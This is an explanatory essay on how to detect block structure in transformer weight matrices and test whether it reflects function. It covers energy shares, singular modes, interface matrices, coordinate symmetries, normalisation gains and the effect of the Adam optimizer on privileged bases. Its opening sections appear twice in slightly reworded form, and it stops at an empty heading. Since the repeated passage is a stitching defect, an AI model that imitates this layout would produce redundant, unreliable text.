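# Block structure in transformer weight matrices: how to measure it and how to test whether it reflects function

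## What block structure in a transformer's weights means

Transformers are the neural networks behind nearly all current language models. A transformer's weight matrices hold most of what it learns in training. They are large tables of numbers that turn one list of values into another. A weight matrix has block structure if its rows and columns can be reordered so that the large numbers fall mostly in rectangles along the diagonal. Each group of outputs then depends mostly on its own group of inputs.

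The word "block" has two other uses in the same literature. A transformer block, or residual block, is a layer of the network, and *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) uses the term for an attention layer followed by an MLP layer (both explained below). Blocks also appear in similarity maps between layers, where the cell in row i and column j shows how alike the activations of layers i and j are over a set of inputs. A bright square in such a map means that several successive layers have similar activations. *Clustering units in neural networks* (Lange, Rolnick and Kording, 2022) sorts the units of one layer by how similarly they function, so that squares in the map mark units that behave alike. Both kinds of map require running the network on data, whereas blocks in a weight matrix depend only on the weights.

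### The matrices of a layer

A language model cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and carries one vector for each token, called the residual stream, from layer to layer. This vector has hundreds of coordinates in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. Each layer has two parts, attention and a multilayer perceptron (MLP). Each part computes something from the stream and adds the result to it.

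Attention moves information between tokens. Several heads work in parallel, each on a small number of coordinates, often 64 or 128. A head multiplies each token's residual stream by a query matrix, a key matrix and a value matrix. The dot product of one token's query with another token's key determines how much of the second token's value reaches the first, and an output matrix maps the collected values back into the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues point out that the output matrix splits into one block of columns per head, so the heads' contributions add up.

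The MLP works on each token separately. It is a sum over neurons, which *Failure by Interference* (2025) writes in the form

$$\mathrm{MLP}(r)=\sum_i \sigma(r\cdot k_i)\,v_i .$$

Neuron i takes the dot product of the residual stream r with its input vector k_i, applies a nonlinear function σ, and adds its output vector v_i, scaled by the result, to the stream. The input vectors are the rows of the up matrix, and the output vectors are the columns of the down matrix. Many recent models, including LLaMA 3 and Qwen3, have a third matrix, the gate. Each neuron in these models has two input vectors, and its activation is the product of their dot products with r, with σ applied to only one of them before multiplying.

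| Matrix | Each row stands for | Each column stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Query, key, value | one coordinate of a head's query, key or value | one residual-stream coordinate |
| Output | one residual-stream coordinate | one coordinate of a head's collected values |
| Up, gate | one MLP neuron | one residual-stream coordinate |
| Down | one residual-stream coordinate | one MLP neuron |

A channel is one coordinate of a matrix's input or output. In the table, each row corresponds to an output channel and each column to an input channel, as in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025). *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) and much code use the transpose, so readers need to know a published heatmap's orientation before interpreting it.

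In a block, a group of MLP neurons is better defined than a group of residual-stream channels. The nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately, which gives the neurons fixed axes. The residual stream has no such axes, and Elhage and colleagues note that one could rotate it, together with every matrix that reads from or writes to it, without changing the model's behavior.

### Energy, singular modes and reordering

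The energy of a matrix, or of any part of it, is the sum of its squared entries (the squared Frobenius norm). Squaring removes the sign and gives large entries most of the say. Take a matrix with four outputs and four inputs:

| | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 | Input 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Output 2 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Output 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Output 4 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 1 |

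In this order there are no diagonal blocks. Now put outputs 1 and 3 first, and inputs 1 and 4 first:

| | Input 1 | Input 4 | Input 2 | Input 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output 1 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Output 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Output 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Output 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |

No entry has changed, and the total energy is still 80. Outputs 1 and 3 form a row group with energy 40, of which 36, or 90%, lies in inputs 1 and 4, the group's active columns. These are half of all the columns, so they would hold 50% of the group's energy if it were spread evenly. With many groups, one collects these shares in a small table called the block-energy matrix.

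Reordering is legitimate because the order of the channels is mostly arbitrary. Shuffling an MLP's neurons doesn't change the function the network computes, as long as the rows of the up matrix and the columns of the down matrix move together. But searching through many orders can also turn up one that makes noise look like block structure.

The singular value decomposition instead writes W as UΣVᵀ, where the columns of V are input directions, the columns of U are output directions, and the diagonal matrix Σ holds a non-negative singular value for each pair. Each pair is called a singular mode, and W maps its input direction to its output direction, scaled by the singular value. The squared singular values add up to the energy, so one can count the modes needed to cover, say, half of it.

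The small matrix has singular values 8, 4, 0 and 0. The first mode weights all four inputs equally and all four outputs equally, so it doesn't distinguish the two groups. It holds 64 of the 80 units of energy. The second mode holds the other 16 and has one sign on outputs 1 and 3 and the opposite sign on outputs 2 and 4. The blocks are therefore visible only in the weaker mode. Modes and blocks are different descriptions of the same numbers, and a strong mode need not belong to any group.

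Some published measurements use both. In *Geometric and Spectral Alignment for Deep Neural Network II*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) built matrices that join adjacent layers of the language models Qwen3-8B and LLaMA3-8B, and of two image models. Each matrix's rows are output channels of the later layer, and its columns are the strongest singular modes of the earlier one. After clustering and reordering, the heatmaps showed groups of rows with most of their energy in their own active columns. The paper warns that permutation and clustering can make a matrix look ordered by themselves, and recommends running the whole procedure on random matrices as well.

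### Structural and functional modularity

*Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* (Béna and Goodman, 2025) distinguishes two properties that are both often called "modularity". Structural modularity means that connections are dense within groups and sparse between them. Functional modularity is the degree to which the groups perform specialised and distinct functions. The paper's criteria for functional modularity go back to the philosopher Jerry Fodor. A module should respond only to certain kinds of input, damage to it should leave the others working, and it should have restricted access to information outside itself. Weak connections between groups are direct evidence of restricted access, but only for a single step of the computation, and they don't establish the other two criteria.

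The matrix above shows why. Its blocks hold 90% of the energy regardless of how the network uses them, because energy depends only on the weights. Energy leaves out three things, any of which can keep the blocks from functioning separately.

One is how large the inputs are. Suppose inputs 2 and 3 usually have the value 10, and inputs 1 and 4 the value 1. Output 1 then receives 3 + 3 = 6 from its own group's inputs and 10 + 10 = 20 from the other group's. Grouping outputs by the contributions they receive would therefore put output 1 in the wrong block.

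What the blocks compute also depends on which inputs occur together. Suppose that in all real text inputs 1 and 2 have the same value, a, and inputs 3 and 4 have the same value, b. Output 1 is then 3a + a + b + 3b, and output 2 is a + 3a + 3b + b. Both equal 4a + 4b, so the two row groups compute the same thing even though their large weights are on different inputs.

Nonlinearities also affect what the blocks mean. If the outputs are neurons whose activation function σ sets negative numbers to zero, a neuron whose input is never positive contributes nothing, however large its weights. In a gated MLP, a neuron's row in the up matrix may use one group of columns while its row in the gate matrix uses another, and multiplying their outputs combines groups that the up matrix kept separate. Whatever the nonlinearity, the next matrix can mix the groups again.

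Large weights can be useless in trained transformers too. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* reports on a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters, which the researchers rewrote as about 331 million direct connections between tokens, positions, learned features and predictions. The largest weight on the direct path from the token "IN" to the predictions favours the continuation "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. This weight affects the model's predictions about a thousand times less than the most influential weights from the same token, and its effect is harmful. Large weights of this kind can arise because many connections share one narrow residual stream, so a useful weight creates useless ones as a side effect. Size is still some guide to usefulness. A feature for Chinese text in the same model has its largest weights on pieces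 of Chinese characters, and those weights do help. But deleting the 70% of connections with the least effect raised the loss by only 0.01 nats. These are connections between tokens and features in a very small model, not entries of a raw weight matrix, so I would carry over only the warning that high-energy weights may not be useful.

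## What block structure in a transformer's weights means

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind nearly all current language models. Most of what it learns in training is stored in its weight matrices, which are large tables of numbers used to turn one list of values into another. A weight matrix has block structure if its rows and columns can be ordered so that the large numbers fall in rectangles along the diagonal. Each group of outputs then depends mostly on its own group of inputs.

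The word "block" has two other uses in the same literature. A transformer block, or residual block, is a layer of the network. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) uses the term for an attention layer followed by an MLP layer (both explained below). "Block" can also mean a bright square in a similarity map between layers, where the cell in row i and column j shows how alike the activations of layers i and j are over a set of inputs. The square marks successive layers with similar activations. Similarity maps can also compare units within one layer. *Clustering units in neural networks* (Lange, Rolnick and Kording, 2022) sorts these units by how similarly they function, so that squares mark units that behave alike. Both kinds of map require running the network on data, whereas blocks in a weight matrix come from the weights alone.

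### The matrices of a layer

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and carries one vector of numbers for each token from layer to layer. This vector is called the residual stream. It has hundreds of coordinates in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. Each layer has two parts, attention and a multilayer perceptron (MLP). Each part takes the stream as input and adds its output back to the stream.

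Attention moves information between tokens through several heads that work in parallel, each on a small number of coordinates, often 64 or 128. For every token, a head multiplies the residual stream by query, key and value matrices. The dot product of one token's query with another token's key determines how much of the second token's value reaches the first, and an output matrix maps the collected values back into the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues point out that the output matrix splits into one block of columns per head, so the heads' contributions add up.

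The MLP works on each token separately. It is a sum over neurons, which *Failure by Interference* (2025) writes in the form

$$\mathrm{MLP}(r)=\sum_i \sigma(r\cdot k_i)\,v_i .$$

Neuron i takes the dot product of the residual stream r with its input vector k_i, passes the result through a nonlinear function σ, and adds its output vector v_i, scaled by that activation, to the stream. The input vectors are the rows of the up matrix, and the output vectors are the columns of the down matrix. Many recent models, including LLaMA 3 and Qwen3, have a third matrix, the gate. Each neuron in these models has two input vectors, and its activation is the product of their dot products with r, after only one of them has passed through σ.

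| Matrix | Each row stands for | Each column stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Query, key, value | one coordinate of a head's query, key or value | one residual-stream coordinate |
| Output | one residual-stream coordinate | one coordinate of a head's collected values |
| Up, gate | one MLP neuron | one residual-stream coordinate |
| Down | one residual-stream coordinate | one MLP neuron |

A channel is one coordinate of a matrix's input or output, so it corresponds to one column or one row. The table puts outputs in rows, as *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) does. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) transposes these matrices, so interpreting a published heatmap requires checking which convention it uses.

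In a block, a group of MLP neurons is better defined than a group of residual-stream channels, because the nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately and so fixes the neurons' axes. The residual stream has no such fixed axes. Elhage and colleagues note that rotating it, along with every matrix that reads from or writes to it, would leave the model's behavior unchanged.

### Energy, singular modes and reordering

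The energy of a matrix, or of any part of it, is the sum of its squared entries (the squared Frobenius norm). Squaring removes the sign and makes large entries count for most of the total. Take a matrix with four outputs and four inputs:

| | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 | Input 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Output 2 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Output 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Output 4 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 1 |

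In this order there are no diagonal blocks. Now put outputs 1 and 3 first, and inputs 1 and 4 first:

| | Input 1 | Input 4 | Input 2 | Input 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output 1 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Output 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Output 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Output 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |

No entry has changed, so the total energy is still 80. Outputs 1 and 3 form a row group with energy 40, of which 36, or 90%, lies in inputs 1 and 4, the group's active columns. These are half of all the columns, so they would hold 50% of the group's energy if it were spread evenly. When there are many groups, a small table called the block-energy matrix lists these shares.

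Reordering is legitimate because the order of the channels is mostly arbitrary. Applying the same permutation to the rows of an MLP's up matrix and the columns of its down matrix shuffles the neurons without changing the function the network computes. However, a search over all possible orders can find one that makes noise look like block structure.

The singular value decomposition instead writes W as UΣVᵀ. The columns of V are input directions, the columns of U are output directions, and the diagonal matrix Σ holds a non-negative singular value for each matching pair of directions. Each pair is called a singular mode. An input along a mode's input direction comes out along its output direction, multiplied by the singular value. The squared singular values add up to the energy, so one can count how many modes it takes to cover, say, half of it.

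The small matrix has singular values 8, 4, 0 and 0. The first mode weights all four inputs equally, and likewise all four outputs. It holds 64 of the 80 units of energy but does not distinguish the two groups. The second mode holds the other 16, with one sign on outputs 1 and 3 and the opposite sign on outputs 2 and 4. The blocks are visible only in this weaker mode, which shows that a strong mode need not belong to any group.

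Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric and Spectral Alignment for Deep Neural Network II*, combine the two descriptions. They built matrices that join adjacent layers in two language models, Qwen3-8B and LLaMA3-8B, and in two image models. The rows are output channels of the later layer, and the columns are the strongest singular modes of the earlier one. After clustering and reordering, the heatmaps showed diagonal or block-dominant patterns, in which groups of rows had much of their energy in their own active columns. They warn that permutation and clustering alone can create visual order, and they recommend also running the whole procedure on random matrices.

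### Structural and functional modularity

Béna and Goodman (2025), in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, distinguish two meanings of "modular" that are often conflated. Structural modularity means that connections are dense within groups and sparse between them. Functional modularity is the degree to which the groups perform specialised and distinct functions. For functional modularity, they draw on criteria that go back to the philosopher Jerry Fodor. A module should respond only to certain kinds of input, damage to it should leave the others working, and it should have restricted access to information outside itself. Weak connections between groups are direct evidence of restricted access, but only for a single step of the computation, and they don't show whether the other criteria are met.

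For example, the blocks in the small matrix hold 90% of its energy however the network uses them, because energy depends only on the weights.

The size of the inputs can change which block an output belongs to. If inputs 2 and 3 are usually 10 and inputs 1 and 4 are usually 1, output 1 usually receives 3 + 3 = 6 from its own group's active columns and 10 + 10 = 20 from the other group's. It therefore belongs with the other block if outputs are grouped by the contributions they receive.

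Which inputs occur together also matters. Suppose that in all real text input 1 equals input 2 and input 3 equals input 4, and call the two values a and b. Output 1 is then 3a + a + b + 3b, and output 2 is a + 3a + 3b + b. Both equal 4a + 4b, so the two row groups compute the same thing on real text even though their large weights are on different inputs.

Nonlinearities can also undo the division. If the outputs are ReLU neurons, a neuron whose input is never positive contributes nothing, however large its weights. In a gated MLP, a neuron's row in the up matrix may draw on one group of columns while its row in the gate matrix draws on another. Multiplying the two results makes the neuron's output depend on both groups, even though the up matrix separates them.

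In trained networks too, a large weight can have little effect on the output. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* reports on a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters, which the researchers rewrote as about 331 million direct connections between tokens, positions, learned features and predictions. The largest weight on the direct path from the token "IN" to the predictions favours the continuation "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. This weight affects the predictions about a thousand times less than the most influential weights from the same token, and the small effect it does have is harmful. This probably happens because all the connections share one narrow residual stream, so training cannot set each of them independently. Deleting the 70% of connections with the least effect raised the model's prediction error by only 0.01 nats.

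Weight size can still be a useful guide. In the same model, a feature for Chinese text has its largest weights on pieces of Chinese characters, and those weights do help. The finding also concerns connections between tokens and features in a very small model, not entries of a raw weight matrix, so for channel blocks it is a warning rather than a refutation. A more direct warning comes from Béna and Goodman, who found that the two modules in small recurrent networks specialised only weakly even when few connections joined them.

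A network can also have separate functions without having blocks. Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, observe that two functions may share units but use different weights, with the units acting only as "wires". Grouping the channels would miss this separation. The functions may also lie along directions that cut across the channels. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, found recurrent networks in which reordering the units barely separated two tasks but a rotation separated them clearly. However, rotation doesn't help when only the weights are available, because the singular value decomposition can make any matrix diagonal, even a random one, by rotating its inputs and outputs. Saha and colleagues avoid this problem by choosing the rotation according to the task each subspace has to support,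 which requires data.

### Why researchers look for blocks

If the groups had separate functions, a person could study them one at a time. A square matrix with 4,096 channels on each side has about 16.8 million entries. If sixteen equal blocks held nearly all of its energy, the fifteen sixteenths of the entries outside those blocks would be close to zero, and a person could study the matrix as sixteen 256-by-256 matrices.

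Separate parts would also make editing safer. Csordás and colleagues note that when different functions use disjoint weights, changing the weights behind one function does not affect the others, which would prevent a network from losing old skills as it learns new ones. Someone who needs only one function could also keep its part and prune the rest. *Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks* (2026) gives some reason to think that such parts exist. Keeping selected weights and masking the others preserved much of a target function and reduced performance on other functions. That study chose a function first and then looked for its weights. A search for blocks starts from the weights instead, so it needs only a saved copy of the model, without data or a prior guess about what the functions are.

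All these uses depend on groups that do separate jobs, whereas a heatmap of the weights shows at most separate wiring. Getting from one to the other takes answers to six questions, in this order:

1. Which matrix, a single one or a product of two, and do its rows and columns stand for channels or for singular modes?
2. What rule puts the rows into groups and picks the columns that go with them, and how much of each group's energy lies in its own columns rather than in those of other groups?
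3. Would a matrix with no learned structure give the same result after the same search for an order?
4. Could something ordinary produce the pattern, such as the boundaries between attention heads or a few channels with very large weights?
5. Does the method find modules in networks where someone has built them in, and none where there are none?
6. What happens to the model's behaviour when someone removes one group and leaves the others alone?

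## Choosing the matrix and its coordinates

A search for blocks can use a single weight matrix or an interface matrix, which combines two successive weight matrices to show how the outputs of the first feed the second. A single matrix is easier to interpret because its rows and columns are both channels, but it covers only one step. For example, an MLP's down matrix writes to the residual stream and a later layer's up matrix reads from it, but neither matrix alone shows which neurons in the earlier layer feed which neurons in the later one. An interface matrix can show this, provided the two matrices follow one another in the network.

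### Three interface matrices

Liu and colleagues define a family of interface matrices that differ in what their rows and columns represent. Let $W_k=U_k\Sigma_kV_k^\top$ be the earlier matrix and $W_{k+1}=U_{k+1}\Sigma_{k+1}V_{k+1}^\top$ the later one. The superscript (R) marks a factor truncated to the R strongest modes.

| Interface matrix | Each row stands for | Each column stands for |
|---|---|---|
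| Latent angular, $(V_{k+1}^{(R)})^\top U_k^{(R)}$ | one mode of the later matrix | one mode of the earlier matrix |
| Output-realized, $W_{k+1}U_k^{(R)}$ | one output channel of the later matrix | one mode of the earlier matrix |
| Physical, $W_{k+1}W_k$ | one output channel of the later matrix | one input channel of the earlier matrix |

The latent angular matrix compares only directions. Its rows and columns index modes, not channels. The entry in row a and column b is the cosine of the angle between the later matrix's a-th input direction and the earlier matrix's b-th output direction. An entry near 1 or −1 means the two directions lie almost along the same line, so the later mode picks up nearly everything the earlier mode produces. Other variants multiply the rows, the columns or both by the singular values, so that strong modes count for more.

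In the output-realized matrix, column b is the later matrix's output when its input is the earlier matrix's b-th output direction. If U_k is square and every mode is kept, this is W_{k+1} in rotated input coordinates, so each row keeps its energy. The earlier matrix supplies only the axes. A further variant also multiplies by Σ_k to include how strongly the earlier matrix amplifies each mode.

The physical matrix is the ordinary product, and only there does a block join a group of output channels to a group of input channels. The published heatmaps use output-realized matrices, so their blocks join output channels to modes. A small example shows how far apart the two can be:

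$$W_k=\begin{pmatrix}3&3\\1&-1\end{pmatrix},\qquad W_{k+1}=\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The earlier matrix has two modes. The stronger one takes the sum of the two inputs to the first output, and the weaker one takes their difference to the second. The output directions are therefore the two channels themselves, and the two interface matrices are

$$W_{k+1}U_k=\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad W_{k+1}W_k=\begin{pmatrix}6&6\\1&-1\end{pmatrix}.$$

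The output-realized matrix has two perfect blocks, but the physical matrix has none because each output draws half its energy from each input channel. Both matrices are correct, since the outputs depend on separate modes but each mode uses every input channel.

Columns that stand for modes can also be unstable. If two singular values are equal, their two directions can be rotated within the plane they span and the decomposition is still valid. If the values are nearly equal, a tiny change in the weights can rotate the directions a lot. Liu and colleagues choose the directions by a deterministic rule, which makes the matrix reproducible, but they caution that the extracted structure then holds relative to that rule. A row's combined energy over the two modes doesn't depend on the choice of directions, so keeping modes with close singular values in the same set of columns is safer.

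Dropping the weaker modes adds an error. For the physical matrix, the paper proves that the Frobenius norm of the error is at most

$$\|W_{k+1}\|_2\sqrt{E_{>R}(W_k)}+\|W_k\|_2\sqrt{E_{>R}(W_{k+1})},$$

where ‖W‖₂ is the largest singular value and E_{>R}(W) the energy in the modes left out. Take two matrices with equal total energy and equal largest singular values, and keep half the energy of each. The bound then works out at 1.41 times the largest norm the full product could have, so it guarantees nothing. To bring it down to a tenth of that norm one would have to keep 99.75% of the energy. The true error may be far smaller, and since the full product is cheap to compute, I would measure the error rather than rely on the bound.

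### When a product matches the computation

Multiplying two matrices makes sense only if the outputs of the first are the inputs of the second, but software checks only their sizes. In a model with square query matrices, the query matrices of two successive layers can be multiplied without an error, even though output 5 of the first is a coordinate of some head's query, input 5 of the second is a residual-stream channel, and nothing in the network connects them. Liu and colleagues also allow zero-padding to make rectangular matrices square, after which any pair can be multiplied. They ask that reports on transformers name the attention or MLP matrices involved, but the captions of their own language-model heatmaps do not name them, so readers cannot tell from the captions which connection the blocks describe.

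| Product | What happens in between | What the product describes |
|---|---|---|
| Output × value, one head | a weighted sum over tokens | how the head maps what it reads to what it writes |
| Transposed query × key, one head | nothing, or a rotation that depends on position | the head's attention scores, up to a constant |
| Down × up, same MLP | the nonlinearity, often with a gate | the MLP as it would be if it were linear |
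| Later up × earlier down | the residual sum and normalisation | the direct path, up to one factor per token |
| Later up × earlier up | the coordinates don't match | nothing in the network |

Products inside an attention head are the cleanest case. Wolanowsky, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2026) explain in *Graph Metanetworks for Transformer Based Language Models* that a head's query and key matrices affect the model only through their product, and so do its value and output matrices. The products must be computed separately for each head, because each head has its own attention pattern, and multiplying the complete output and value matrices merges heads that fetch information from different tokens. The simple query–key product is not enough for the many models that use rotary position encoding, which rotates queries and keys by amounts that depend on token positions.

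The product of an MLP's down and up matrices can be a badly wrong description of how its outputs depend on its inputs. Suppose two ReLU neurons read the same channel x with weights 1 and −1, and both write to one output with weight 1. The product is 1·1 + 1·(−1) = 0, as if the output didn't depend on x, but the network computes max(x, 0) + max(−x, 0) = |x|. Inserting a diagonal matrix between the two, with 1 for each active neuron and 0 for each inactive one, makes the product exact for a given input. Which neurons are active varies with the input, so finding this diagonal matrix requires data. In a gated MLP, the plain product also omits the gate.

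Between layers the difficulty is milder. The residual stream is a sum, so a later up matrix multiplies an earlier MLP's contribution together with everything else in the stream. The product of the later up matrix and the earlier down matrix gives the direct path from the earlier neurons to the later ones. Elhage and colleagues (2021) call the entries of such products virtual weights. The product omits indirect paths, in which a layer in between changes the signal first. If those paths carry most of the effect, blocks in the product are weak evidence of which earlier neurons affect which later ones.

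Normalisation comes just before the later matrix. Its common form, RMSNorm, divides each token's vector by the root mean square of its coordinates, then multiplies each channel by a learned gain. The divisor is a single number per token, so it scales the whole product without changing the energy shares, but the gains do change them. Suppose a row of an up matrix is (3, 1) and the gains of the two channels are 1 and 3. The raw row has 90% of its energy in the first column. Multiplying each column by its gain gives (3, 3), with 50% in each. This step, called folding in the gains, should come before any energy measurement on a matrix that takes its input from the residual stream.

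### Changes of coordinates that leave the function alone

Many different sets of weights compute the same function, and a block is only as meaningful as the coordinates it is written in. Wolanowsky and colleagues list the changes that a decoder-only language model allows. One can:

- permute the neurons of each MLP;
- permute whole heads within a layer;
- apply any invertible linear map to a head's queries and undo it in its keys, and likewise for its values and output matrix;
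- permute the residual-stream channels, in the same way throughout the model.

Permutations don't affect a block search, which reorders rows and columns anyway, but general invertible maps can change which blocks it finds. In a head of size 128 without rotary encoding, one can replace the 128 rows of the query matrix with any 128 linearly independent combinations of them and adjust the key matrix so that the attention scores stay the same. Blocks among those rows therefore depend on an arbitrary choice, so the product of the query and key matrices is the better object to study.

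The free rotation of the residual stream, mentioned earlier, works only once one has folded in the gains, because it would otherwise mix channels with different gains. (Older layer normalisation also subtracts the mean over the channels, a linear step that one can build into the matrices that write to the stream.)

Take W = diag(2, 1). Each row has all its energy on the diagonal, a share of 1. Now rotate W's input by 45 degrees and change the preceding layer A to match:

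$$R=\frac{1}{\sqrt2}\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\1&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad A\to RA,\qquad W\to WR^\top=\frac{1}{\sqrt2}\begin{pmatrix}2&2\\-1&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The function is the same, since WRᵀRA = WA. The total energy is still 5, and the singular values are still 2 and 1. But the energies are now 2 and 2 in the first row and 0.5 and 0.5 in the second, so the diagonal share of each row has fallen from 1 to 0.5 and the block structure is gone.

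Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, applied a random rotation of this kind throughout a trained model with 200 million parameters, whose normalisation had one gain for all channels. The test loss, about 3.02 nats, rose by much less than the variation between random seeds.

Rotating the residual stream does not change the interface matrix formed by multiplying a later layer's up matrix by an earlier layer's down matrix. A rotation R turns the up matrix into W_up Rᵀ and the down matrix into R W_down, so R cancels in the product. The product's rows correspond to later neurons and its columns to earlier neurons, and the nonlinearities fix both sets of axes. This makes it the best-defined place to look for channel blocks, although it covers only the direct path between the two layers. An up matrix alone has fixed axes only on its neuron side,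 and a head's value–output product has no fixed axes because both sides are residual-stream channels.

A neuron's scale is not always fixed either. Doubling a ReLU neuron's input vector and halving its output vector doesn't change the network's output, and the same is true of a neuron's row in the up matrix of a gated MLP. The shares within that row stay the same, but its energy quadruples, so it counts four times as much in the total of any row group that contains it. Scaling every such row to the same length and moving the factor into the down matrix removes the ambiguity.

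#### Permutation and rescaling controls in a study of post-training

Wang (2026), in *Block-Level Weight-Space Structure Persists Under Post-Training*, measured several of these changes by comparing base language models with their instruct versions. "Block" in the title means a transformer layer. For eight pairs of models, the average cosine similarity between matching weight matrices was about 0.99 or higher in every layer. To test whether the architecture's symmetries could explain this, Wang applied changes that preserve the function to one layer of several models.

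Shuffling the 8,960 neurons of one MLP in Qwen2.5-1.5B changed its outputs by less than 0.00001, but the similarity between the base and instruct MLPs dropped from about 1 to 0.002. The attention controls covered three models:

| Average attention similarity to the base model | Unchanged | Heads shuffled | Channels rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.9999 | 0.13 | 0.97 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.9999 | 0.07 | 0.97 |
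| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.9994 | 0.15 | 0.94 |

Wang rescaled the weights by multiplying each normalisation gain by a random factor between 0.5 and 2 and dividing the matching columns of the query, key and value matrices by the same factor. The similarity fell only slightly, but the relative distance between the weights grew 7 to 23 times. Energy is more sensitive than cosine similarity to this rescaling. Dividing a column by 0.5 multiplies its energy by 4, and dividing it by 2 divides its energy by 4, so the ratio between two columns' energies can change by a factor of up to 16. A block pattern could appear or vanish as a result, which is another reason to fold in the gains.

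Post-training evidently leaves each neuron and head in its place, so one could apply a grouping found in a base model to the instruct version without matching the neurons first. This may not work after heavier training, since versions of Qwen2.5 with further pretraining on code or mathematics had similarities of only 0.52 to 0.75 with their base models. The study doesn't look for blocks inside a matrix, and two models can have nearly identical weights without either having blocks.

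### Whether training favours some axes

Although the residual stream can be rotated freely, the axes in a trained model may not be random. If they were, each feature would spread over all the channels, and the columns of an up matrix would show no groups even in a model with neatly separated functions. Looking for groups of residual-stream channels is therefore worthwhile only if training tends to align features with individual channels.

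There is good evidence that activations align to some extent with individual channels. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah measured the kurtosis of the activations, a statistic that rises when a few values are far larger than the rest. It should be 3 if features lie in random directions. In their 200-million-parameter model it was far higher, and in a typical layer 20 to 60 of the 1,280 channels sometimes took values beyond ±6. When they randomly rotated the same activations, the kurtosis was almost exactly 3.

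They then trained two models with fixed random rotations. In the first, all the layers computed in one shared set of coordinates, which a single rotation separated from the stream's coordinates. The kurtosis in the stream was close to 3, but the extreme values reappeared in the layers' shared coordinates. The second model had a different rotation at every point where a layer read from the stream or wrote to it, and the extreme values nearly disappeared. Both models performed as well as the ordinary one. Transformers therefore don't need preferred axes, and the preference builds up mainly when the layers share coordinates. The researchers ruled out normalisation as the cause and found strong evidence against rounding errors. The main remaining candidate was the optimizer, Adam, though they didn't claim to have proved it.

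Adam divides each weight's update by a running estimate of the size of that weight's gradient, so its steps depend on the choice of coordinates. Suppose the gradient for two weights is (3, 1). On its first step, Adam moves both weights by the same amount, in the direction (1, 1), ignoring the overall sign. If we rotate the coordinates by 45 degrees, the gradient becomes (1.41, 2.83). Adam again moves equally along both new axes, but in the original coordinates this step is (1.41, 0), so the second weight doesn't change. Plain gradient descent would move along (3, 1) in the original coordinates in both cases.

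Singh (2026), in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, trained pairs of transformers that initially computed the same function and differed only by a rotation of each head's queries and keys. Gradient descent kept the pairs together, but Adam separated them at the first step, by about ten thousand times as much as it separated copies that differed by a perturbation of 10⁻⁷. By the end of training with Adam, the pairs' query–key products differed by 56% in relative Frobenius distance. Under orthogonal changes of coordinates like these, Adam's training depends on the choice of axes but not on their order or signs.

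This shows that Adam depends on the axes, but it doesn't show that Adam produces unusual channels. Caples and Neuhaus tested that more directly in *Adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*. They trained the same 12-million-parameter model on children's stories with Adam and with stochastic gradient descent with momentum, until both reached the same loss. The excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) passed 100 with Adam and stayed near 0 with gradient descent. Their report is a forum post about one small model, and gradient descent needed about 16 times as many steps, but the result is what we would expect from the earlier experiments. The choice of optimizer is therefore relevant to a block search. Singh shows that Muon, a newer optimizer that treats each matrix as a whole, doesn't depend on the choice of axes in the way Adam does, so findings about Adam-trained models may not carry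 over to models trained with Muon.

None of this shows that residual-stream channels fall into groups. A few extreme channels are enough to raise the kurtosis, and the hundreds of others could still be arbitrary mixtures. Channels would form blocks only if the basis were also preferred for ordinary channels, and these experiments didn't test for that.

A matrix without visible blocks can also implement a simple computation. In *Symmetry Reveals Layerwise Dynamics*, Lutz, Haris and colleagues (2026) trained small attention-only transformers to classify points from a few labelled examples. The query–key and value–output products showed little visible structure. The researchers then trained new models that randomly permuted the feature and label coordinates before each attention layer and restored the original order after it, using a new permutation on every pass. The weights of these models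 formed a regular pattern, from which the researchers could write down each layer's update. When averaged over five training runs, the probabilities that the two kinds of model gave to the correct class matched closely (R² above 0.98 over 10,000 tasks).

Some of that regularity comes from the constraint, since a layer that must work under every permutation gains little from treating one feature channel differently from another. The models also had a single head per layer, no MLPs and no normalisation. Still, the unconstrained models behaved almost identically to the constrained ones even though their weights looked disordered, so a heatmap without blocks is weak evidence that the computation has no simple structure.

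## Grouping the rows and columns

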